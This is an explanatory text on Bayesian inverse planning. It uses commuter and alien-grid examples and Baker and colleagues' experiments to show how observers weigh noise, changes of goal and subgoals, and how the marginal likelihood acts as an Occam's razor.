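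Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, did not consider the marginal likelihood's sensitivity to prior assumptions a defect, though critics have often pointed to it. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a particular prior would generate the data, so it should change when the prior does. By that reasoning, an observer who believes errands happen only at shops and one who believes they can happen anywhere hold different theories of commuters, and the same path should affect them differently.

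### Is marginal likelihood the right test?

Lotfi and colleagues also objected that the marginal likelihood measures how probable the data were before the model had learned anything, while people choosing between models often want to know how well each will predict new data after learning from the old.

Suppose a subgoal is equally likely to be at any of 1,000 places, and only one of them is compatible with the agent's path. A subgoal at that place predicts the path with certainty, so the marginal likelihood of the subgoal class is 1/1,000. The simple goal gives the path a probability of 1/252, so with even prior odds it is favoured by about four to one. But we also learn from the path where the subgoal must be, if there is one. From then on, the subgoal class predicts this path with certainty, while the simple goal still gives it a probability of 1/252. If the agent really has a subgoal,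 the subgoal class will therefore make much better predictions, despite its lower marginal likelihood.

An observer who picks the simple goal because it is more probable, and then predicts from that goal alone, loses this information. The inverse-planning models keep it by averaging their predictions over all goals. In this example, the averaging observer gives the subgoal a probability of 20%, and so puts the probability that the agent will repeat the path at about 20%. If the agent does, the odds become 63 to 1 in favour of the subgoal.

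Lotfi and colleagues accept the marginal likelihood as a way to test fixed hypotheses. Their example is the orbit of Mercury, whose irregularities astronomers once tried to explain by an unseen planet or a cloud of debris. General relativity could have fit few other orbits, so it has a much higher marginal likelihood than its more flexible rivals. Asking whether a commuter had an errand today is also a test of hypotheses, because it concerns what produced a path already taken, while asking which route the commuter will take tomorrow is a matter of prediction.

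Lotfi and colleagues also showed that the razor doesn't protect an observer who adjusts the prior to suit the data. The likelihood of any hypothesis is also the marginal likelihood of a model whose prior allows only that hypothesis. If an observer sees the staircase and then adopts the theory that agents always take exactly this staircase, the theory has a marginal likelihood of 1, against 1/252 for the simple goal. In their own demonstration, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set a statistical model's average prediction before any data were included, and trained the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The trained model followed the training points closely but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere.

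The opposite mistake, underfitting, is also possible. A prior wide enough to include the best explanation may also include many bad ones, which lower the average likelihood. An observer who used the marginal likelihood of a few paths to decide how far away subgoals can be might choose an area too small to include the real subgoal. Lotfi and colleagues note that this bias disappears with enough data.

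Lotfi and colleagues' partial remedy is the *conditional marginal likelihood*, which uses the first part of the data only for learning and scores the model on the rest. In the example with 1,000 places, the observer would use the first path to locate the subgoal and score only the second, which favours the subgoal by 252 to 1 instead of 63 to 1. This rewards good prediction, but it ignores how much the subgoal class benefited from chance in including a place that fitted the first path. They say that optimising this measure can still lead to overfitting.

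Later writers have disagreed about how much of the criticism stands. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) defends the marginal likelihood using PAC-Bayes theorems, which give an upper limit, valid with high probability, on a model's average error on new data from the same source. A higher marginal likelihood lowers that limit. *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) makes the same connection. Lotfi and colleagues had already examined this connection and were not persuaded that it justifies choosing models by marginal likelihood. A model with a smaller upper limit on its error can still have a larger actual error than another model.

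*Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) offers some practical support. Many measures calculated from a trained network change with incidental details of the training, whereas a bound based on the marginal likelihood rises when the data contain more wrong labels and ranks three standard image datasets correctly by difficulty. But these results concern telling hard data from easy data, while Lotfi and colleagues criticised using the marginal likelihood to choose between models of the same data.

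*On Bayesian Model Selection*, a blog post responding to their paper, goes further and argues that several competing measures can be said to follow from Occam's razor, and that any of them, including the conditional version, can fail to identify the model that predicts best. It finds that a measure close to cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from fitting, is often more reliable for prediction. It also recommends that researchers consider complexity when deciding how probable each model is in advance, instead of assuming that all models are equally probable, which would bring back the explicit penalty.

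An observer who sees only one path can't use most of these alternatives. Cross-validation needs other paths to hold out, and the PAC-Bayes term containing the marginal likelihood shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. The observer therefore has to rely on the prior, including its assumptions about where subgoals can be and how often the agent strays.

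## Three explanations of a detour: noise, a change of goal or a subgoal

Baker and colleagues opened their 2009 paper with a woman who is walking down a street when she stops, turns round and runs the other way. They offered three explanations: she may be behaving erratically on the way to her goal, she may have changed her goal, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter, and be rushing to her next goal. Their three models correspond to these explanations. The single-goal model can explain a strange path only as noise. The other two also allow for noise, but the changing-goal model adds a change of goal and the subgoal model adds a subgoal. An observer can compare the explanations by calculating how much each one lowers the log-probability, measured in nats.

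### The price of noise

Suppose an agent on an open 17-by-8 grid starts eight squares due west of its end state and gets there by taking four diagonal steps north-east and then four south-east. Its path is 11.3 squares long and the shortest path is 8, so its *excess cost*, D, is 3.3.

To see what the simple goal makes of this path, give each step a *shortfall*, the amount by which it lengthens the journey compared with the best step available:

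shortfall = cost of the step + distance to the goal afterwards − distance to the goal before

When the observer adds up the shortfalls, the distances to the goal from the intermediate points cancel. The sum is D, the length of the path minus the distance from the start to the goal. In the example, each of the first four steps has a shortfall of 0.83 and the last four have none.

Under the softmax rule, the probability of a step is exp(−β × shortfall) divided by a normalising term, which is the sum of the same expression over all the available actions. The log-probability of the whole path is therefore

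ln P(path | simple goal) = −βD − Σ ln(normalising term)

Now suppose the agent had a subgoal at the corner where it turned. It took a shortest route to the corner and a shortest route from there to the end state, so it wasted nothing and the term βD disappears. If the normalising terms are about the same under both goals, the subgoal improves the fit by about βD nats. (These figures again use optimal values, not the noisy-policy costs of Baker's thesis.)

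The subgoal also has a lower prior, κ/N against 1 − κ for the simple goal. It is therefore the more probable explanation when

βD > ln N + ln((1 − κ)/κ)

With N = 136 and κ = 0.6, the right-hand side is the penalty of 4.5 nats from the previous section. The table shows how long a detour has to be to cross that threshold and the result for the example path, with the normalising terms calculated exactly.

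| β | Detour needed (squares) | βD for the example (nats) | Exact gain in fit (nats) | Odds, corner subgoal to simple goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 1 to 12 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 | 25 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 16.6 | 18.4 | about a million to 1 |

The exact gains are a little larger than βD because, partway through the detour, an agent with the simple goal would have two equally good steps to choose from, which leaves less probability for the step the agent actually took. But using βD still leads to the right conclusion at all three values of β.

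The determinism β sets how long a detour must be before a subgoal becomes a more probable explanation than noise. Explaining the detour as noise lowers the log probability by β nats for every wasted square, while adding a subgoal lowers it by a fixed 4.5 nats however long the detour is. In 2007, Baker and colleagues described β as "weighing randomness against high-level goal structure".

Because each subgoal adds a fixed penalty, one long detour is better evidence of a subgoal than several short ones. Suppose the agent wasted the same 3.3 squares in three detours of 1.1 squares each. At β = 2, explaining them as noise still carries a total penalty of 6.6 nats. But a subgoal that explained one of the detours would remove only 2.2 nats of that, less than half the penalty it adds, so the observer should attribute all three to chance. The commuter whose route home is fairly direct, with small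 deviations here and there, fits this pattern.

Researchers in computer science have also used excess cost to infer where someone is going. Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains*, considered a traveller in an airport who might be heading for any of several boarding gates. For each gate, the excess cost so far is

cost of the path so far + distance from here to the gate − distance from the entrance to the gate

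The first term is the same for every gate, so it doesn't affect which gate is most likely. Masters and Sardina proved that an observer can rank the gates correctly from the entrance and the traveller's current position, without knowing the path between them.

This means the observer has to watch much less of the journey, but it works only because each candidate goal is a single end state. A stop for coffee adds the same amount to the excess cost of every gate, so it doesn't change their ranking. The observer has to know the route to find out whether the traveller wanted coffee.

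A detour can also be measured by the ratio between the observed cost and the lowest possible cost, instead of the difference. Masters and Sardina note that Vered and Kaminka used this ratio, and that earlier research had found it a good match for human judgement. The ratio gives the same detour less weight on a longer journey. A detour of 3.3 squares makes an 8-square walk 41% longer, but an 80-square walk only 4% longer. Under the softmax rule, the penalty is βD for both walks.

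The softmax rule also treats each step as a new choice that doesn't depend on the previous one. It can therefore assign too high a probability to doubling back, a weakness that *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) identified in a model with this kind of noise.

### When a wall explains the detour

The distances in these formulas are the lengths of the shortest routes around any walls, so D depends on the surroundings as well as on the path. Suppose a wall runs from the bottom edge of the grid up to the square just below the corner where the agent turned. The agent's path is then a shortest path, so D is zero. A subgoal at the corner no longer improves the fit, because the shortest route to the end state already goes through it. The subgoal explanation still has a lower prior, so the simple goal is 91 times as probable.

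If someone then cuts a gap in the wall on the direct line to the end state, D goes back up to 3.3. The agent takes the same path in all three cases, so the evidence for a subgoal comes from the shorter route that it could have taken and didn't.

Baker and colleagues simulated a similar case in 2006, using displays based on experiments with infants. They first gave the model an agent's curved path over an obstacle to an object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way and used the model to calculate the probabilities of a straight path and the old curved path. The straight path was much more probable. When there had been no obstacle from the start, the model inferred a subgoal along the curve, and the two paths were almost equally probable.

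### A change of goal

In the changing-goal model, an agent can turn at a place it did not mean to visit, because it may switch to a different goal after each step. In their 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues set the probability of a switch to γ and divided it equally among the other goals. In Baker's thesis, the agent instead draws a goal from the full set with probability γ, so it sometimes draws the one it already had. The numbers below use the thesis version.

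Suppose there are three possible goals, A, B and C, and γ is 0.25. The agent then keeps its goal with probability 5/6 and switches to each of the other two with probability 1/12. Switching to a particular goal is a tenth as probable as keeping the current one, a difference of 2.3 nats in log probability. If β is 2, a change of goal becomes a better explanation than noise once the agent has wasted about 1.2 squares.

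A change of goal can therefore carry a much smaller penalty than a subgoal. In the first 2009 experiment, where a subgoal could be almost anywhere on a grid of 153 squares, the penalty for a subgoal was about 5 nats at the best-fitting κ of 0.5. The penalty for a change of goal is smaller because the agent has only two other goals to switch to. The restriction to three goals also means that a change of goal can't explain a trip to an unmarked square, since the agent must have been heading for one of the three before it turned.

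Allowing the agent to switch goals also lowers the probability of a path on which it never switches. Each time the agent could have switched but kept its goal, the probability of the path under a constant goal is multiplied by 5/6. Over a path of 13 steps, this can lower the log probability by up to 2.2 nats. So the Bayesian Occam's razor applies here as well, and the changing-goal model does worse than the single-goal model on a path that goes straight to one goal.

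The model also forgets. Before each new step, the observer's probability for a goal becomes

(1 − γ) × P(goal | path so far) + γ/3

which pulls every probability part of the way back towards 1/3. Suppose the observer is 99% sure of A and gives B and C 0.5% each, odds of 198 to 1 for A over B. Allowing for a switch lowers the odds to about 9.5 to 1. If the next step is 20 times as probable under B as under A, B becomes about twice as probable as A. An observer who ruled out switching would still think A ten times as probable as B.

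However long the agent has been walking towards A, the odds of A over B just before the next step cannot exceed 10 to 1. A smaller γ raises this limit, so the observer needs more evidence to accept that the agent has changed its goal, while a larger γ lowers it, so the observer soon gives little weight to the agent's earlier steps.

At γ = 1, the observer treats all three goals as equally likely before each step and judges by that step alone. Baker and colleagues used this limiting case as an alternative to their models, a *last-move heuristic* in which the agent's goal is probably whatever it has just moved towards. If the heuristic predicted people's judgements as well as the other models did, there would be little reason to think people combine evidence from a whole path.

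The idea came from research on how people read intentions from movement. In *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*, Barrett, Todd and colleagues (2005) showed 12 German adults 40-second animations of two arrowheads moving around a screen and asked whether the pair were chasing, fighting, courting, following, guarding or playing. The participants were right 75% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing. The researchers had chosen the clearest examples of each activity, and 40 seconds is much longer than a single move. This is good evidence that movement alone can reveal an intention, but it doesn't show that people use only the latest movement.

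Robotics researchers also model changes of goal. *I've Changed My Mind* (2025) describes a robot working with a simulated cook who may begin one recipe and finish another. The researchers tested the robot with a cook who never changes recipe, one who changes but always acts efficiently, and one who changes and also makes poor choices. The third cook's behavior combines a change of goal with noise, as the changing-goal model does.

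### Judging the goal while the agent is moving

In the first of the 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues asked people to name an agent's goal partway through its journey. Sixteen volunteers at MIT watched short animations of an agent moving about the grid. The experimenters told them that the moving circle was a member of an intelligent alien species, and that each video showed a different alien heading for a different goal.

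The three goals were the letters A, B and C. A was always in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, while C could be in any of four places. A wall, either solid or with a gap in the middle, rose from the bottom edge. When the wall had a gap, some aliens went through it and others went around the wall. This gave 36 combinations of goals, wall and path.

Each animation stopped before the alien reached its goal. Participants chose the most likely goal and then rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale. The researchers stopped the paths at different points, which produced 99 animations. They showed the shortest first so that participants judged the beginning of a path before seeing how it continued.

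The gap affected people's judgements as the excess-cost calculation predicts. With a solid wall, an alien bound for A and one bound for B both had to go round, and people thought the two goals about equally likely until the alien had passed the wall. With a gap, going round was a detour for B, and people lowered their ratings of B while the alien was still on its way round. If it then turned towards B, they quickly changed their minds. Under the changing-goal model, the alien had probably been heading for A or C and then switched to B.

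In the displays with a gap, the models differed most at two stopping points just past the wall. Suppose an alien has gone round the wall and its latest steps suit A and B equally well. It then takes a step that clearly favours B.

| | Latest steps suit A and B | After a clear step towards B |
|---|---|---|
| People | A nearly twice as likely as B | B |
| Single-goal model | A | still A |
| Changing-goal model | A | B |
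| Subgoal model | A | B, but only weakly |
| Last-move heuristic | A and B about equal | B |

People remembered that the alien had ignored the gap, but they disregarded that evidence once the alien made a decisive move. The single-goal model gives old evidence too much weight to match this pattern, and the heuristic gives it none.

Over the whole experiment, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.82 for the single-goal model, 0.97 for the changing-goal model, 0.93 for the subgoal model and 0.96 for the heuristic. Because the models have different numbers of adjustable parameters, the researchers used a form of cross-validation. They fitted each model to a random sample of the ratings and measured how well it predicted the rest, repeating this 10,000 times, so an extra parameter that fitted only chance variation in the sample would not have improved the predictions.

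The changing-goal model outperforms the heuristic by a small but statistically significant margin (p = 0.032). All four models made similar predictions on most of the animations, and the heuristic's worst errors all came from the displays with a gap at those two stopping points. The evidence for memory of the path therefore comes from a minority of the displays, which the experimenters included to distinguish the models.

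The single-goal model matched people best at β = 0.5, the lowest value the researchers tried. A β this low means that the aliens' movements are very noisy, which was the model's only way to explain an indirect path. The other two models could also explain some turns by a change of goal or a subgoal, and they matched people best at β = 2 and β = 2.5, respectively.

### Judging the goal afterwards

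In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues reused the same paths but asked about the alien's earlier goals. Another 16 people saw each path up to the last stopping point from the first experiment. In each of the 95 displays, a red cross then marked an earlier point, and participants rated which goal the alien "had in mind" when it was there.

Suppose an alien goes round a wall that has a gap in it and then turns towards B. An observer who assumes that its goal never changed must find the one goal that best explains the entire path. The observer gives the same answer whether the cross is near the beginning or the end, because the path is the same in both cases. The subgoal model's answer doesn't change either, because a complex goal has a single end state that stays fixed throughout.

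People's answers were closest to the final destination when the cross was near the end of the path, and often differed from it when the cross was earlier. The changing-goal model correlated best with people's answers (0.95), followed by the heuristic (0.91), the subgoal model (0.58) and the single-goal model (0.57). Baker and colleagues had reported a higher correlation of 0.78 for the subgoal model in 2007, but that too was far below the changing-goal model's.

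The changing-goal model can give different answers because it combines evidence from both sides of the cross. The steps before the cross suggest where the alien was going when it got there, and the steps after it suggest where it was going when it left. Steps farther from the cross have less influence because the alien has had more chances to change goals in between.

The fading was rapid in the version that best matched people's ratings, where γ was 0.65. With three goals, even complete certainty about the alien's goal at one step gives odds of only 2.6 to 1 in favour of that goal over each of the others at the next step. The model therefore relied mainly on movements close to the cross. People's ratings at matching points in the two experiments were also similar, with a correlation of 0.89, according to the 2007 paper. Seeing how the path ended did not lead people to reinterpret all of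 its beginning.

Baker and colleagues called this definitive evidence that people use the idea of changing goals in a retrospective task. It is strong evidence that people can use the idea when asked what an agent had in mind at a particular moment. But such a question suggests that the answer may differ from one moment to the next, and the researchers thought the task might have encouraged people to infer changes of goal. They had also told participants that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go, which may be why the best-fitting β fell from 2 to 0.5. The experiment is weaker evidence that someone who simply watches a walker turn would think of a change of mind before an errand.

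The task also put the subgoal model at a disadvantage, because the researchers compared people's ratings with the model's inferences about the alien's final destination. A fairer comparison might use its inferences about the subgoal the alien was pursuing at the cross. This would help only where the path reached one of the letters before turning, because an alien that turns away halfway to A has not completed a subgoal there.

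### Choosing between kinds of goal

The changing-goal model best predicted people's judgements in the first two experiments, and the subgoal model did in the third, where people predicted an agent's next route. These models also had the highest marginal likelihoods, which fits the hierarchical account in the previous section. Participants may have inferred what kind of goal the aliens had as well as where each one was going. The table shows how many nats each model's log marginal likelihood was below the best model's, and the correlations from the first two experiments.

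| | Single-goal | Changing-goal | Subgoal | Last-move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, correlation with people | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 1, nats behind the best | 131.7 | 0 | 9.7 | 136.6 |
| Experiment 2, correlation with people | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 2, nats behind the best | 286.1 | 0 | 27.7 | 235.7 |
| Experiment 3, nats behind the best | 220.7 | 57.8 | 0 | 155.0 |

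A lead of 9.7 nats multiplies the odds by about 16,000, and one of 27.7 nats by about a trillion. These factors overstate the evidence, because the calculation in Baker's thesis treats every trial as new data even though the trials overlapped. In the second experiment, 95 trials came from 36 displays, and trials that shared a display differed only in where the cross was. If each display counted once, the lead in that experiment would be nearer 10 nats, which would still multiply the odds by tens of thousands.

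The 9.7-nat lead in the first experiment also depends on the prior, which allowed a subgoal on almost any square. If participants thought that only five places were plausible subgoals, and the aliens' turning points were among them, the penalty for each subgoal would be about 1.6 nats instead of 5. Reducing the penalty by that much on three or four paths would erase the lead. The subgoal model won the third experiment by 57.8 nats, so such changes are less likely to reverse that result.

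Below first place, the models rank differently by marginal likelihood than by how well they match people's judgements. In the first experiment, the last-move heuristic has the lowest marginal likelihood, below even the single-goal model, yet it matched people better than the subgoal model did. In the second experiment, its log marginal likelihood is more than 200 nats lower than the subgoal model's, but it again matched people better, this time by a wide margin.

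This is possible because the marginal likelihood depends on how well a model describes the aliens, while the correlation depends on how well it describes the people watching them. An alien that picked a new goal at every step would hardly ever walk so steadily, so a model that assumes this has a low marginal likelihood. But a poor theory of how agents move can still give a good guess about where one is going, since an agent's last step usually points towards its goal.

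The researchers drew the paths themselves, so the marginal likelihoods don't measure how often real walkers change their minds or run errands. The changing-goal model has the highest marginal likelihood in the first two experiments because some of the aliens ignored a gap and then turned towards the goal on the other side of it. The subgoal model has the highest in the third because the researchers repeatedly sent an agent through the same midpoint. The match between the highest marginal likelihood and people's judgements is evidence about observers, but the three results aren't independent because the first two experiments used the same paths.

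The match may have another explanation, because the experiments differed in their questions as well as in the paths they showed. Asking what an alien had in mind at a certain moment suits a model in which goals change, while asking about the same alien's next route suits one in which goals last. Participants may have inferred the kind of goal from the question rather than from the paths. To test this, an experimenter could ask two groups the same question, showing one group paths that suggest changes of mind and the other paths that suggest subgoals.

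## How evidence for a subgoal builds up over several paths

A commuter who goes a few blocks out of the way one evening and passes a market may have wandered there by chance. If the commuter makes the same detour on five evenings, chance is an unlikely explanation, although none of the five walks is stranger than the first. The prior penalty for assuming that the market is a subgoal applies only once, however many walks follow. Explaining the walks by chance instead requires a new accident each time, and the probabilities of those accidents multiply.

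For a possible subgoal at a particular place v, the log odds against the simple goal after n paths are

ln odds = gain₁ + gain₂ + … + gainₙ − penalty

where each gain is the logarithm of P(path | subgoal v) ÷ P(path | simple goal). On the grid of 136 squares, with κ at 0.6, the penalty is 4.5 nats. The sum depends on two assumptions that Baker and colleagues made in 2006. The agent has the same goal on every path, and once the observer knows that goal and the surroundings, one path carries no further information about the next.

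### Three small detours

Suppose an agent starts two squares due west of its end state. Two steps east would take it there, but it goes one step north-east and one step south-east. Its path is 2.83 squares long instead of 2, so the excess cost D is 0.83. At β = 2, explaining the detour as noise lowers the log-probability by about 1.66 nats, much less than the 4.5-nat penalty for a subgoal. If the agent keeps repeating this path, the totals are as follows.

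| Paths seen | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain from the subgoal (nats) | 1.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Odds, subgoal to simple goal | 1 to 17 | 1 to 3 | 1.6 to 1 | 8 to 1 | 44 to 1 |

The subgoal becomes the better explanation at the third path. Calculating the normalising terms exactly gives a gain of 1.56 nats per path, and three paths are still needed. An observer who thinks the agent is more reliable needs fewer paths. At β = 5, each detour adds about 4.1 nats, so two paths are enough. At β = 0.5, about a dozen are needed.

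A change of goal also has to happen again on every path. In the earlier example with three possible goals, the penalty for one switch was 2.3 nats, about half the penalty for a subgoal. Over three paths, the penalty for switching adds up to 6.9 nats, while the penalty for the subgoal stays at 4.5.

The evidence adds up only if the detours lead to the same place. Suppose the commuter strays towards the market on Monday, the post office on Tuesday and the park on Wednesday. A constant subgoal at the market explains only Monday's walk. To explain all three walks by errands, the observer would need a separate subgoal for each, and each subgoal lowers the log probability by 4.5 nats. If treating a detour as noise lowers it by only 1.66 nats, chance remains the better explanation however many weeks the pattern continues.

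If the goal is assumed to be constant, a single path can also count heavily against a subgoal. Suppose a commuter shops at the market on four evenings out of five and walks straight home on the fifth. The fifth walk counts heavily against "home by way of the market" as the goal on every evening. This simple model can't represent a commuter who has more than one plan for the same destination.

### Why the starting point matters

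In 2009, Baker and colleagues related these patterns of evidence to *equifinality*, a term the psychologist Fritz Heider used in *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958). They quote his description of it as "the invariance of the end and variability of the means". Heider thought this distinguished intentional causes from others. Someone who wants to be in a certain place will get there from wherever they start, by whatever route is open. For a subgoal, the end that stays the same is a point partway along the route.

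The word "equifinality" also has a sense that involves no intentions, which the systems theorist Ludwig von Bertalanffy used. *Equifinality* illustrates this sense with a marble in a round-bottomed bowl. The marble rolls along a different path from each starting point but always settles at the lowest spot.

People crossing a river with only one bridge similarly all pass through the same point, even if none of them meant to visit the bridge. A shared point is therefore good evidence of a subgoal only if the agent had a shorter route that avoided it. The lack of another crossing already explains why the paths meet, just as the wall explained the detour earlier, so adding a subgoal at the bridge doesn't improve the fit, however many crossings the observer sees.

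Changing the starting point can make a detour much longer. Suppose the subgoal is one square north and one square west of the end state. From two squares west of the end state, going through the subgoal adds 0.83 squares, as in the table. From four squares east, the agent has to walk past the end state to the subgoal and come back, which adds 2.83 squares. At β = 2, that single path provides about 5.7 nats of evidence for the subgoal, enough to outweigh the penalty without any repeated paths.

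Different routes also help to show where the subgoal is. On the 5-by-5 lattice, with simple and complex goals equally likely beforehand, suppose the agent takes the central staircase four times. The odds that it has a subgoal rise from 0.56 to 1 after the first path to 5.8 to 1 after the fourth. But nine points on the staircase could be the subgoal, and if there is one, even the most likely point, (3,2), has only a 20% chance of being it. If the agent instead takes four routes that share only (3,2) between the start and the end, the odds of a subgoal are just 1.2 to 1, but if there is one, it must be at (3,2).

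In this model, identical paths are better evidence that the agent has some subgoal, but varied paths are more useful for identifying it. To predict the agent's route from a new starting point, an observer needs to know which subgoal it has.

In practice, identical paths are weaker evidence for a subgoal than these odds suggest. The softmax rule treats each stray step as an independent error, so without a subgoal, four identical detours count as four separate coincidences. But real mistakes often repeat. A commuter may make the same detour every evening out of habit, or because they wrongly believe the direct road is closed, without wanting anything at the corner. A path from a new starting point can help distinguish these explanations from a subgoal. If the commuter crosses town from the doctor's office to the same corner, neither the habit nor the mistaken belief explains the trip.

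### The mouse and the cheese

In their 2006 experiment, Baker and colleagues looked for this build-up of evidence in people's judgements. Sixteen observers watched animations of a mouse running through a box with one internal wall. The mouse started from a different place each time and ran to a piece of cheese. The researchers told the observers that the mouse had learned to take a more or less direct path to the cheese from any starting point.

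Every observer saw two sets of four paths. In the simple-goal condition, all four were fairly direct. In the complex-goal condition, the mouse first ran straight to a spot in the middle of the box and then to the cheese. The first path was the same in both conditions. After each path, observers saw two possible routes from a new starting point, one direct and one through the middle spot, and rated which the mouse would take on a scale from 1 (definitely the direct route) to 7 (definitely the indirect one).

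In the simple-goal condition, observers leaned towards the direct route throughout. In the complex-goal condition, they leaned towards it just as much after the first path, but their average rating moved towards the indirect route with each later path.

The mouse passed through the middle spot on all eight paths, including the direct ones. Observers expected the indirect route only when the mouse had gone out of its way to reach that spot, as the bridge example would suggest. If they had only noted where the paths crossed, they would have expected that route in both conditions.

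The researchers had told observers that the mouse ran more or less directly, which gave them a prior in favour of the simple goal. Their initial preference for the direct route is therefore weaker evidence of how people reason than their later ratings, in which they gradually gave up that expectation.

The model's predictions followed the same course as the ratings, but the comparison was lenient because Baker and colleagues fitted two parameters to only eight average ratings. The model produces log odds between the two test routes, which can take any value, while the ratings run from 1 to 7. They converted the log odds to the rating scale with an S-shaped curve, choosing its bias and gain to bring the predictions as close as possible to the average ratings. The bias sets which log odds correspond to the middle of the scale, and the gain sets how steeply the ratings change around that point.

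Because the bias was a free parameter, we can't tell from the fit how strongly people prefer simple goals. A larger prior penalty would lower the model's log odds in favour of the indirect route, but a different bias could make up most of the difference. The curve by itself could not produce ratings that rose steadily in one condition and stayed low in the other.

### Predicting an alien's next route

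The third of the 2009 experiments was a larger version of the same task. Baker and colleagues showed 23 people from MIT's pool of volunteers an alien moving about the 136-square grid. An orange triangle marked its goal, and every path ended there. The researchers varied three things:

- whether the alien's paths to the goal were direct or indirect
- whether a wall rose from the bottom edge of the grid
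- whether the possible subgoal was far from the goal, on the square just above where the wall stood or would have stood, or nearer to it

This gave eight conditions, each with a new alien. The first two factors defined four groups, which the researchers labelled A to D, and each group had a near and a far version.

Each condition had four trials. On each trial, participants watched one new path while the earlier ones stayed on the screen. They then saw two routes from a different starting point, one direct and one through the possible subgoal, and rated from 1 to 9 which the alien was more likely to take, with 5 meaning equally likely. Participants knew that the four paths in a condition came from the same alien, and the researchers asked them to ignore what they had learned about earlier aliens.

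In Baker and colleagues' design, corresponding paths in A, C and D started from the same places, while those in B started from the mirror-image places on the other side of the wall. The wall stood between the alien and its goal in A, so a direct path had to go round it, whereas in B the alien went up to the possible subgoal without having to go round anything.

| Group | Wall | Paths | Point shared by all four paths | Did people infer a subgoal? |
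|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Direct | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | Indirect | Yes | Yes, most strongly |
| C | No | Direct | No | No, least of all |
| D | No | Indirect | Yes | Yes |

In B and D, people became more confident of the indirect route as they saw more paths, and the subgoal model closely matched how quickly their confidence grew. People were more confident in B than in D, and when the subgoal was far from the goal than when it was near. Both differences follow because each path adds more evidence for a subgoal when its detour is larger.

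Group A has the same structure as the bridge example. All four paths go through one point because of the wall, so the gain from a subgoal there is close to zero on every trial, and the odds of that subgoal stay near their low starting value. In group C the paths share no midpoint, so each new path rules out more of the places a constant subgoal could be. This is why people rated the indirect route lower in C than in A, although the alien took direct paths in both.

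Group A is also the best evidence in the experiment for an Occam's razor, because people predicted the direct route. A subgoal usually improves the fit slightly even on a direct path, so an observer who judged by fit alone would have inferred a subgoal at the point that all of A's paths shared and predicted the indirect route.

The choice of routes shown to participants might have drawn their attention to the subgoal without any inference, but it can't explain the results by itself. One of the two routes always passed through the subgoal, so anyone who hadn't thought of a subgoal during the first path would have seen one suggested right afterwards. Participants got the same hint in A and C, where they did not come to expect the indirect route.

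### Why the other models failed

The average cross-validated correlation with people's ratings was 0.96 for the subgoal model, −0.03 for the single-goal model, and 0.54 for both the changing-goal model and the last-move heuristic.

The single-goal model is too rigid. The end state was obvious from the first path, so the model predicted the direct route on every trial, regardless of what the alien had done before or the value of β. That prediction agrees with people in A and C but not in B and D. The correlation is close to zero because the model's predictions did not rise and fall with people's ratings.

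The changing-goal model and the heuristic can both explain a trip to the subgoal as a switch of goals, but they leave the agent free to switch to any goal on the next path. Because neither model naturally carries a goal over from one path to the next, the researchers had to extend them for this task. In the extended version, which Baker describes in the thesis, the alien has only two possible goals, the triangle and the place where the subgoal might be. The model learns from the example paths how often the alien pursues each.

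This was a big advantage, because the subgoal model had to consider every square on the grid. The changing-goal model could learn that the alien spent half its time heading for each place, but it could not learn that the subgoal came first. An alien that visits two places in no particular order might go straight to the triangle, or might turn back halfway. The changing-goal model matched people best when the alien could choose its goal again at almost every step. The last-move heuristic is the limiting case, in which the alien chooses again at every step, and this explains why the two had the same score.

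These low scores show that people can represent a lasting goal with an ordered part. They are weaker evidence that people weigh subgoals as Bayes' rule prescribes, because none of the rival models could represent a subgoal. A harder test would have included a subgoal model that lacks the razor, such as one that always selects the best-fitting subgoal. The Group A results suggest that such a model would have done worse, but the researchers did not report a score for one.

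### How much the correlation of 0.96 can prove

Baker and colleagues replaced the adjustable curve they had used in 2006 with a fixed one. They standardized the model's log odds and used the cumulative normal distribution to convert them to positions on the rating scale. This left no bias or gain to fit, but it preserved only how each prediction compared with the model's others. A model that greatly overestimated the probability of subgoals in every condition could still have scored well if its predictions had the right order and spacing. The result therefore supports the way evidence accumulates in the model more than it supports any particular threshold, such as the 4.5 nats in the example.

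The researchers also chose the model's parameters to fit the judgements, trying 10 values of β and 20 of κ. The best combination, β = 5 and κ = 0.6, gave a correlation of 0.97. Cross-validation lowered this only to 0.96, so the fit did not depend on tailoring the parameters to chance variation in the ratings. But the held-out ratings came from the same eight conditions as those used for fitting, so the model could predict them well and still fail in a new kind of environment.

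The choice of β matters because below 1.5, as Baker explains, the subgoal model tended to treat the indirect paths as noise and so learned little from them about the alien's next route. The best value was higher than in the first two experiments, where it had been 2.5 and 1 for the same model. The researchers attributed this to the straighter paths in the third experiment, which is plausible. If so, β describes what people assume about a particular set of aliens, and someone observing real people would have to estimate it for each new person.

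All 23 participants came from one university's volunteer pool, and all the paths were drawn on a small grid with a single marked goal. Most importantly for the razor, the model allowed at most one subgoal, and the researchers never showed participants an alien that needed two. The model checked every possible subgoal, which a computer can do with 136 squares. Two ordered subgoals would give about 18,500 combinations for each end state, and three would give about 2.5 million.

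## Inferring an unknown number of subgoals and plans

A commuter who shops at the market on four evenings and walks straight home on the fifth has two plans for the same destination. A *plan* here is an ordered, possibly empty list of subgoals on the way to a given end state. An observer who allows for several plans has to infer both the number of plans and the number of subgoals in each. This leaves more room for overfitting, because a separate plan for every walk, with a subgoal at every square, would fit best. The observer also can't check every possibility, since there are 115,975 ways to divide even ten walks into groups.

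### A restaurant with unlimited tables

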